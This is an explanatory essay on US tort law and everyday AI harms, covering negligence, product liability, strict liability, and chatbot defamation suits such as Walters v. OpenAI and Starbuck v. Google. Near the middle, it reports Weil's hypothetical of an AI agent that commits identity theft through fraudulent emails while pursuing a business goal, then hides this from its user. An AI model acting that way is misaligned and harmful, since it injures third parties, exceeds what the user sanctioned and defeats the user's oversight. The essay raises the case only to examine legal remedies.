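# Tort Liability for Everyday AI Harms: Misinformation, Bias and the Design of a Liability Framework

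## What a civil claim requires and which AI harms are in question

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash, a punch, a botched operation, or a false accusation that ruins a business. The person who sues is the plaintiff, the other side is the defendant, and the usual remedy is money. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, deter conduct that may cause them, and punish wrongdoers.

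Tort rules are general, so they cover a new technology without a new statute. American courts have already begun to hear tort suits over AI chatbots. The harms in question are everyday ones, such as a chatbot accusing a real person of an invented crime or giving a customer wrong information, or hiring software rejecting one group of applicants more often than another.

### The parts of a negligence claim

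Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. California's standard jury instruction, which he quotes, defines negligence as "the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm" and tells jurors to ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. To succeed, a plaintiff has to prove all four elements of the claim, which are duty, breach, causation and damage.

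Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. This is rarely a problem in cases of bodily injury or property damage, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The duty is much narrower for lost money and emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim against the developer or anybody else, because nobody owed her a duty to guard against that kind of loss. He wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

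Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. Courts look at expert opinion, industry practice, and whether the defendant broke a safety statute. Scholars disagree about how much this inquiry can cover in AI cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor who argues for stricter AI liability, compares it to the inquiry after a car crash, when courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. So a plaintiff must point to a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil thinks this will be hard while nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous thing can itself be the breach, and in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) a Pennsylvania court said this of a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The dispute probably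 matters less for everyday harms, since the plaintiff can often point to a specific failure, such as a complaint the company ignored or a test it never ran.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach (factual cause) and that the link between them was direct enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause). Weil illustrates proximate cause with a traffic case. One driver carelessly cuts off another, who brakes, loses thirty seconds, and is hit at an intersection two miles later. The collision would not have happened without the delay, but the careless driver is not liable because nobody could have foreseen it. With AI, much will depend on how generally courts frame the question. It is entirely foreseeable that a chatbot will say false things about somebody, but a particular falsehood about a particular person is almost never foreseeable.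 An existing rule helps plaintiffs a little, since it requires the general type of harm to be foreseeable but not the exact manner in which it came about.

Damage, finally, means an injury that the law recognizes. According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a Lewis & Clark Law School teaching handout, the jury ordinarily decides whether the plaintiff suffered any harm, but the judge alone decides whether the law recognizes that harm. Traditionally, the harm had to be physical injury to the plaintiff's body or property, with exceptions such as some cases of emotional distress. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without such injury. A suit can therefore end before anyone examines the defendant's conduct.

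### Claims that do not depend on carelessness

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. Courts seldom add activities to this category, and a chatbot that misstates a refund policy falls far outside it.

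Under product liability, makers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defective products. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can usually bear the loss or insure against it better than an injured consumer can.

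How strict this liability is depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, and even perfect quality control is no defence. Weil doubts that AI will produce many of these defects; the equivalent would be shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. More often the plaintiff will object to the design, and will typically have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. A maker can also be liable for inadequate warnings.

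Before applying product liability, a court has to accept that the AI system is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence. Even if courts treated software as a product, product liability would not cover systems that nobody sells, including many models that developers post online for free.

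Some older torts, such as battery, depend on what the defendant intended. The Congressional Research Service also classifies defamation (making a false spoken or written statement that harms another person's reputation) as an intentional tort. This label fits AI awkwardly, since a company whose chatbot produces such a statement will not usually have intended anything about the person concerned. The First Amendment also limits when plaintiffs can win defamation suits, because these suits penalize speech.

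Legislatures can also create claims that judges never developed. Discrimination is the main example for AI. Some anti-discrimination statutes remove two of the obstacles above. They recognize a lost job or a refused loan as an injury, and they let a plaintiff rely on disparate impact, a rule's unequal effect on different groups, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. A statute can also set statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that the defendant owes without proof of the exact loss. A 2026 Florida bill, for instance, proposed letting minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation.

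### Who pays, and how much

An AI system cannot be a defendant. It is not a legal person and has no money, so a plaintiff must trace the harm to a human being or a company. The possible defendants are the developer, which builds the model or system; the deployer, which uses it on or for other people; and the user, who gives it instructions. One company can fill two of these roles, and the victim may be the user or an outsider. A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously.

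Jurors may still want to assign fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American participants to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, based on short written accounts. About 36% assigned some to the AI system. When told that the system could not bear fault, participants often moved part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the deployer, in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on the measure. That range is wide, and online participants reading a short account differ from jurors who have sat through a trial, but a jury that shifted fault to the victim would reduce the victim's damages.

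The amount a victim can recover depends on the state. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under comparative negligence, the victim's share is subtracted, leaving an award of $99,000. Under contributory negligence, the victim's 1% fault bars the claim entirely. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of the liable defendants, so the rich defendant may have to pay all $99,000 and then seek a contribution from the other. If each defendant is liable only for its own share, the rich one owes $1,000 and the victim must try to collect the remaining $98,000 from the poorer one. In an AI case, the poorer defendant could easily be a small deployer and the rich one a large developer. For discrimination claims over automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado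 law divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their relative fault.

The award consists mainly of compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the plaintiff's loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover harms without a price, such as pain. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. These generally require malice or recklessness, so an ordinary mistake doesn't qualify, and statutes and the Constitution limit their size.

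### Suing after harm and regulating before it

A tort suit begins after someone has been hurt. Regulation can apply earlier, because a legislature or agency can set safety standards or require a licence, and can fine a company that ignores them even if no one has yet been harmed. A regulator has to specify in advance what a safe system requires, whereas a court looks back at one injury and decides whether this defendant should pay for it. Tort suits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that final judgment often comes several years after filing, and most viable claims settle without producing any new law.

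In practice the two work together. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance does not normally protect a defendant by itself. But a federal statute can displace state tort claims, which lawyers call preemption. Legislators who want to preserve those claims can add a savings clause, which says that the statute leaves them in place.

### Four invented cases

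A homeowner asks a chatbot about a roofing contractor, and it answers that he was convicted of fraud. He has never been charged with a crime. The homeowner hires someone else, so the contractor loses the job and some of his reputation. His natural claim is for defamation, against the company that built and runs the chatbot. Courts have long recognized this kind of injury, but fault is hard to establish because no employee wrote the sentence, chose it or knew that it was false.

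Suppose the chatbot on an airline's website tells a traveller that she can change her ticket without charge. The airline then refuses to let her, and she pays $600 for a new one. She is both the user and the victim, the airline is the deployer, and a separate software company is the developer. The facts are fairly clear, but her loss is purely economic, so the hard part of a negligence claim is establishing a duty of care, especially against the developer, with which she has no contract.

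Suppose next that a 56-year-old woman applies for thirty jobs with employers that all use the same screening tool, and every one rejects her within hours. The tool gives older applicants lower scores. She has lost the chance of a job and its wages, and a discrimination statute gives her a better route than negligence. Causation looks hard to prove because she never sees her score and each employer can say it would have rejected her anyway. She must also decide whether to sue the employers, as deployers, or the tool's developer.

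Finally, two days before an election, thousands of voters in one county get a phone message in the synthetic voice of a local official, saying that the vote is a week later. Some of them stay at home and lose their vote, and the county no longer has an election that people can trust. Damage is the first difficulty for a tort claim, because nobody has suffered physical injury, property damage or financial loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues name election interference among the harms that tort law handles poorly for this reason, and add that injuries spread over many people are difficult to litigate in any case. It may also be impossible to find whoever used the AI tool to make the message.

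### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Much of the legal writing on AI liability is about far larger losses. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster on the scale of thousands of deaths or more, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attacks vital infrastructure on its own. Much of that harm would be what Weil calls practically noncompensable, meaning too large for any defendant or insurer to pay, or so disruptive that no working court would be left to hear the case.

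The first of two remaining questions is how far existing claims already cover people like the contractor, the traveller, the applicant and the voters. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the common law's general-purpose tools are ready for new technology in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the matter uncertain, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because many parties share responsibility.

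The other is what a regime aimed at catastrophe would have to add to help these four. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for one of Weil's talks, describes his version as strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Under strict liability, the contractor would not have to prove fault, but the voters' loss would still not be an injury that a court recognizes.

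## The argument that existing liability law can do most of the work

Some legal scholars think AI needs few new rules because people it harms can already sue. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would leave the common law alone and let judges apply it to AI case by case. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool for governing AI, but he wants legislatures to strengthen it first, mostly by making developers strictly liable. Both distrust detailed safety rules that officials write in advance.

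### Old rules and new machines

Tort rules define wrongs, and the tool used to commit them rarely matters. In Dickinson's example, a robber who threatens a victim and takes her property commits the same torts whether he carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun, so the invention of the gun requires no new law.

Dickinson's historical example is the elevator. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857 but removed it because customers refused to ride. When elevators later injured people, courts mostly applied ordinary negligence law. Builders had to take due care over materials and workmanship, and could be at fault even if they had followed industry custom. Legislatures also passed special elevator laws, some of them strange. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson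 takes this as a warning against writing laws for one kind of machine. But other elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which sound like sensible precautions, so the history supports his argument only in part.

He then turns to AI. ChatGPT generated a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery, and Meta's Llama model generated one that the activist Robby Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. No human wrote either statement, but Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law has never required the defendant to write the words. The defendant must have published them and been at fault, which can mean careless design or leaving the statement up after learning that it is false. In 1983, a Georgia court applied libel law to a phone book that had printed a repair shop's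 slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson likewise argues that existing fraud and consumer protection law covers a shopping site with a fake countdown timer.

Dickinson argues against adding even a few AI statutes, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan for a whole society is scattered among its members, and that much of it is never written down. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, the local roads and weather, and how much risk people in each place would accept for a faster trip. Dickinson thinks nobody can collect all this knowledge. A judge doesn't have it either, but only has to decide one dispute, after the facts are known. Dickinson also expects big technology companies to shape new rules in their own favour, and agencies to be slow to update them.

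Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, makes a similar case against the AI-specific rules that Colorado and New York City have adopted. He predicts that these rules will discourage people from using AI and favour rich organizations over start-ups.

### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

When the chatbot in the earlier example calls the roofing contractor a fraudster, he loses work even though he never dealt with the company that built the chatbot. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction a negative externality. Harmed customers can at least switch to a competitor, as Weil notes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), but outsiders like the contractor don't have that option. The standard remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it.

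Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot's false accusations cost outsiders $2 million a year, and that a checking system costing $500,000 a year would cut those losses to $500,000. The system is worth having because it prevents $1.5 million of harm a year. A company that pays for none of the harm has no financial reason to buy it, but if the company had to pay for all of the harm, buying the system would cut its yearly costs from $2 million to $1 million.

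A tax could also make companies pay, but Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, explained on AXRP why he prefers lawsuits for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can measure and tax emissions, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He thinks AI has no obvious unit to tax, because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but that victims can often identify the system that injured them.

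Weil claims two more advantages for liability. First, a company owes nothing if its system harms nobody and more as the harm increases, so legislators don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. Second, the company looks for precautions itself, so officials don't need to know which ones work. The company usually knows far more about its own system than the government does. Under regulation, officials have to choose the precautions, and Weil expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax. Companies also have little reason to do more than the rules require.

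Both advantages depend heavily on strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes the usual precautions can cause a great deal of harm and owe nothing. As Weil accepts, it then has little reason to invent better precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Courts have not yet accepted this comparison, and it doesn't fit a chatbot's everyday mistakes. So for everyday harms, Weil's argument mostly supports changing the law.

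### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with part of this. They think tort law adapts to new technology more easily than regulation does, and that companies would find it harder to influence many courts in many states than a single agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulators act and to support the regulators afterwards. Weil's 2024 article is a reply to them.

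One of their worries is that these cases will be hard to prove. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which system. Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to say what a careful developer would have done, and many of the experts who could tell them have close ties to the companies. Weil answers that strict liability makes the court's job easier because nobody has to decide what reasonable care required. He adds that regulators face similar technical questions earlier and with less evidence, before any system has failed. His answer addresses the problem of expertise well, but it doesn't help a victim who doesn't know that AI was involved.

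They also worry that courts will develop the law too slowly. Weil largely agrees, which is one reason he wants legislatures to set the liability rules early. On this he disagrees with Dickinson, who wants judges to develop the rules.

Another problem is that the companies that release the most AI may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so each would have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see some promise in insurance but note doubts about how well insurers monitor the companies they cover. For disasters too large to insure, Weil relies on punitive damages after near misses.

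Strict liability might also discourage useful products. An AI company doesn't collect all the benefits it creates, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a system that would have done more good than harm. Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits directly, through grants or prizes. He argues that excusing companies from paying for injuries is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one.

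Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that investigates the dangers of its product creates a record that a plaintiff can use against it. Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, now thinks that any duty to pay compensation has this effect, and that changing the liability rules probably can't prevent it. In September 2024 he argued for building on tort law because regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he called for laws that would let independent parties check developers' safety work. He is mainly concerned with severe risks, but an employer could have the same reason not to test its hiring software for bias. Weil expects strict liability to have the opposite effect, because a company that pays for every injury gains by finding ways to prevent injuries.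 Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger may depend on how much it costs a company to fix what it finds.

### Unsettled norms, conflicting states and small firms

By contrast, Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, worries about too much state law, whether from judges or legislatures, and wants Congress to prevent fifty different regimes. He grants that tort law has adapted well to new technology. But he thinks it is too early to rely on it heavily for AI, because people have not yet agreed on what responsible AI development looks like, and judges without technical training could steer the industry in ways nobody intended.

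Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If experts disagree about the risks, a legislature will struggle to write good safety rules, but a court can wait for an actual injury. This argument is stronger for strict liability than for negligence, since a jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs some idea of what precautions are normal.

Frazier also counts more than 1,000 AI bills under consideration, most of them in the states, and fears companies will need lawyers to keep track of dozens of laws. Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere, and that strict liability gives companies no list of required steps that could differ between states. He overstates how uniform the law is. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that states have treated lawsuits against gun manufacturers over mass shootings very differently, and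 they expect similar differences over the misuse of AI. Weil does accept that there is a case for a single federal liability rule.

Frazier is also concerned about small firms because they can't afford the compliance departments that large laboratories have. Strict liability would spare them some paperwork, but they would still owe damages. Weil's compulsory insurance could also be expensive for a firm with little money and no safety record.

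### Whether the law applies, whether victims win and whether companies change

People in this debate tend to conflate the claims that tort law applies to AI, that an injured person can win a case, and that the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful.

There is strong evidence that existing liability law applies to AI. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and is wary of tort liability, calls it "ambient", meaning that it covers everything unless a statute says otherwise. No statute exempts software in general. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI and Google by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Her claims included negligence and product liability, neither of which required an AI statute.

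Plaintiffs who can sue under existing law may still lose. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case, so it will not produce a jury verdict on fault. Ball describes a "liability wall" that has long protected software companies in practice. Their products rarely cause physical injury, nobody is sure what counts as careful programming, and customers accept terms that disclaim responsibility. Such terms could weaken the airline traveller's claim if she agreed to any, but the contractor agreed to none.

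Dickinson acknowledges that how existing law applies to these technologies is "not yet settled", and that some victims will be unable to prove fault. He thinks courts have ways to help them. For example, a court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug. But he is also willing to leave some victims without a claim and let private insurance cover their losses. If the victim's own insurer pays instead of the developer, Weil's reason for relying on liability no longer applies.

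Weil gives an example of a claim that could fail under current law. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides what it has done. The user had no way of knowing. The victims would have to show that the developer neglected a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to make the developer liable in such cases, which suggests that existing law is not enough.

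The claim about companies' conduct is the least certain, because it depends on the other two and on what companies expect. In the invented example of the checking system, the company saves money by buying it only if victims recover more than a third of their losses. If they recover a tenth, the company pays $200,000 a year without the system and $550,000 with it, so it probably won't buy it. How many injured people sue and win therefore matters a great deal, as does timing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that it is the expectation of liability that changes behaviour, and that courts can't announce their rules before a case arrives. In his 2024 and 2025 articles, he reasons from incentives and gives no measurements of how AI companies have responded to lawsuits.

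Weil values lawsuits against private companies mainly for deterrence, and on AXRP he called compensation "a happy byproduct" of them. But deterrence comes too late for someone who has already lost a job or a reputation, and a system built mainly to deter could still leave many victims without compensation.

### Harms that give nobody a claim

Weil also concedes that some harms, which he calls legally noncompensable, lie outside tort law however strict the rules are. Some have causes too indirect for a court to accept. If Meta released a model openly, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system in response, he thinks nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for the result. He suggests that open releases may need direct regulation. He also classes political disinformation and election interference, such as the faked phone message to voters, as noncompensable.

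## False statements and fabricated images of identifiable people

The roofing contractor whom a chatbot calls a fraudster, unlike the misled voters, has an injury that courts recognize. In a defamation suit, he must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed him. These elements are much the same from state to state, though the details vary, as Vu (2025) explains in *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*.

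In most AI defamation cases, nobody disputes that the statement was false, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). A language model produces text by predicting one word after another, and when it lacks reliable information it may produce a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination.

Sometimes the model combines true facts into a false statement. Microsoft's Bing search engine combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Its summary described the educator by his nickname, the Aerospace Professor, and included the false claim that he had been sentenced to eighteen years in prison. Battle sued in 2023, but the court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, so *Battle v. Microsoft* may never produce a published ruling.

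Sergii Grybniak, who raised money by selling crypto tokens, sued Google and X after their AI tools told users that federal court rulings had found him responsible for fraud or deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the judge found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and Grybniak settled without admitting the allegations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Eugene Volokh counts his suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts as of June 2026. None of the American suits described here has produced a verdict for the plaintiff.

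### Would a reader take the words as fact?

A false sentence defames someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. AI companies argue that their warnings about mistakes keep reasonable readers from taking the output that way.

The argument succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI. The judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation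 liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these three reasons as independent of one another.

The judge based the first of these on what Riehl knew. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link he gave it and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate answers, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before. He also had the real complaint and worked out within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

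Few readers are in that position. The homeowner who asks about a roofer has no court file to compare with the answer and may not know that chatbots invent convictions. The Georgia ruling therefore doesn't establish that a disclaimer protects a company against every claim. Eric Goldman, who thought the suit hopeless, points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone were enough, there would be no point in bringing these cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes Volokh's separate objection that even if people trust a chatbot no more than gossip, gossip can do serious damage, and the law generally allows suits over it.

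A defense based on disclaimers is harder to make for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over Overviews stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, though no such lawsuit existed. According to the complaint, the Overviews cited several web pages, none of which contained the claim. The readers were people searching for a solar installer, and the links made the accusation look researched.

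In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, Mealey's (2026) reports in *Google*. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of a similar suit against Google proceed. The plaintiff, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google pointed to its warning that AI "may include mistakes", but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

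A German court has gone further and rejected the argument. When users typed the name of the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond into Google, the search box suggested adding the word "scam". If they did, an AI Overview said the company was known for dubious practices and described a supposed subscription trap. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on February 10, 2026 still returned much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, which cites the court record.

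In June 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading the statements or face fines of up to about $285,000. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the linked pages didn't support the accusations. It also treated the Overview as Google's own statement, because the system had combined material from several sites into a text that none of them contained.

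The ruling is a temporary injunction (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026), and Google has announced an appeal. It orders Google to stop but awards the publishers no compensation. American judges rarely issue such orders before a trial because the First Amendment protects speech. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how an American court would rule, but its point about the links applies equally to Wolf River's complaint.

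### Did anyone else read it?

In defamation law, publication means only that the statement reached someone other than the plaintiff. If the law treats the AI company as the speaker, a single chatbot answer to one user can count as publication. A user who then posts the chatbot's accusation on a neighbourhood website can be liable alongside the company, and Quinn Emanuel notes that the saved prompts and answers may show whether the user had reason to doubt it.

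Proving that the statement reached someone else can still be difficult. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same text, so the plaintiff can bring a copy to court. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private. If the contractor asks it about himself and sees the accusation, that doesn't prove that any customer saw it.

Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers from its AI tools, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The answers included claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that he had not identified who received the answers. Judge Meghan Adams refused on July 24, 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

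Starbuck says the chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, which is his largest piece of evidence. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the system of constant falsehood and then rely on its output. Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware courts at this stage accept a plaintiff's factual claims and ask only whether he could possibly win. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh doubts that a chatbot's "admissions" are evidence of anything. He is probably right, because a system that makes up criminal convictions could also have made up the number of users.

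Starbuck also says that two people approached him after seeing the accusations. One was a woman whose mothers' group had read a Google AI biography of him while deciding whether to support his business causes. This is much better evidence, but his lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two would eventually have to be named and questioned. Starbuck may not have to show that they believed what they read, because the test under Delaware law is whether a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. The Georgia judge, by contrast, gave weight to Riehl's disbelief.

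Adams decided only that the case could proceed to discovery. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she took no position on that question. She left the disclaimers for later because she didn't know what wording had appeared or who had seen it. She also did not find that anyone at Google was at fault.

### Whose state of mind counts

A private person like the contractor generally has to prove negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. It doesn't require ill will, despite its name, but the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than an ordinary civil claim requires.

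Both standards assume a human speaker. When a reporter writes that a roofer is a convicted fraudster, a court can ask what the reporter believed and checked. But a chatbot's answer usually reaches the user before anyone at the company has seen it. Volokh argues that the company, not the AI, must have known the statement was false or been reckless about it. Adams applied a stricter form of this rule, under which Starbuck must eventually show that the particular people at Google responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

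That leaves the two routes to fault that Dickinson takes from Volokh: careless design, and leaving a falsehood up after learning of it.

**Careless design.** Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent just for releasing a system it knew would hallucinate. The Georgia judge rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, and that would be strict liability instead of negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations "industry-leading".

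Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice because OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the standard. It will probably always meet that standard, while smaller competitors may not. A plaintiff who wants a court to look beyond industry custom has to name a precaution. In Wolf River's case, an obvious candidate would be checking that the page cited for an accusation contains it. An expert would have to show that such a check was feasible and would have caught the error, which would be expensive for one contractor.

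The design argument helps a public figure even less. The Georgia judge treated Walters as one and found no actual malice because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. A developer can know that its system sometimes makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence is false.

**Continuing after notice.** A complaint can give a company knowledge that a statement is false. Volokh thinks there might be actual malice if Google's executives and lawyers knew about specific falsehoods and the company kept publishing them. Quinn Emanuel points out that courts traditionally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint can't make an earlier statement malicious. But if the chatbot repeats the accusation after the complaint, the company has arguably published it again.

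Several plaintiffs have based their cases on complaints that the company ignored. Starbuck told Meta repeatedly that its AI was falsely linking him to the Capitol riot and accusing him of Holocaust denial, then sued. The case settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The settlement suggests that ignored complaints give a plaintiff some leverage, but it created no legal rule.

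In the Google case, Starbuck relies mainly on two letters that reached the company's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Adams had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have described the same accusations and reached people who could have fixed the problem. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling the engineers responsible. Adams was not convinced, because building and managing an AI system is a team effort, but she left the question open.

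The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. He says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologized for an unknown error in its AI. His amended complaint of October 14, 2026 alleges that an Overview in June 2026 still described him as serving a life sentence without parole, and that one in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

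Those two statements may deserve different treatment. If Google knew that the life sentence was invented and an Overview repeated it a year later, Keene has a good argument that Google disregarded the truth. The drug accusation is harder, because a complaint about one falsehood doesn't give the company notice that its system will produce another. Starbuck's earliest complaints raise a similar problem, because they concerned 2023 answers linking him to a white supremacist, not the accusations in his suit. A court could treat a complaint as a warning to check anything damaging that the system generates about that person, or only as notice of the reported falsehood. The broader reading fits the technology better, since a model can replace a blocked accusation with a slightly different one.

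The contractor only needs to prove negligence, and a complaint would make the company's carelessness much easier to show the next time. It doesn't help him with the answer that already lost him a job, because he found out about it too late to complain.

### Proving the loss

Damages were the simplest issue in *Walters*. Walters said under oath that the answer had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for any loss. He asked instead for presumed damages, which some states allow without proof of loss when the statement accuses someone of a crime. The judge held that his admission rebutted the presumption, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He couldn't get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a plaintiff to request a correction or retraction first and he had not. Presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice,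 since the statement concerned a matter of public interest.

Wolf River is in a far stronger position. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google about the attorney general's lawsuit. The complaint describes one customer who gave up a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive assured them the story was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

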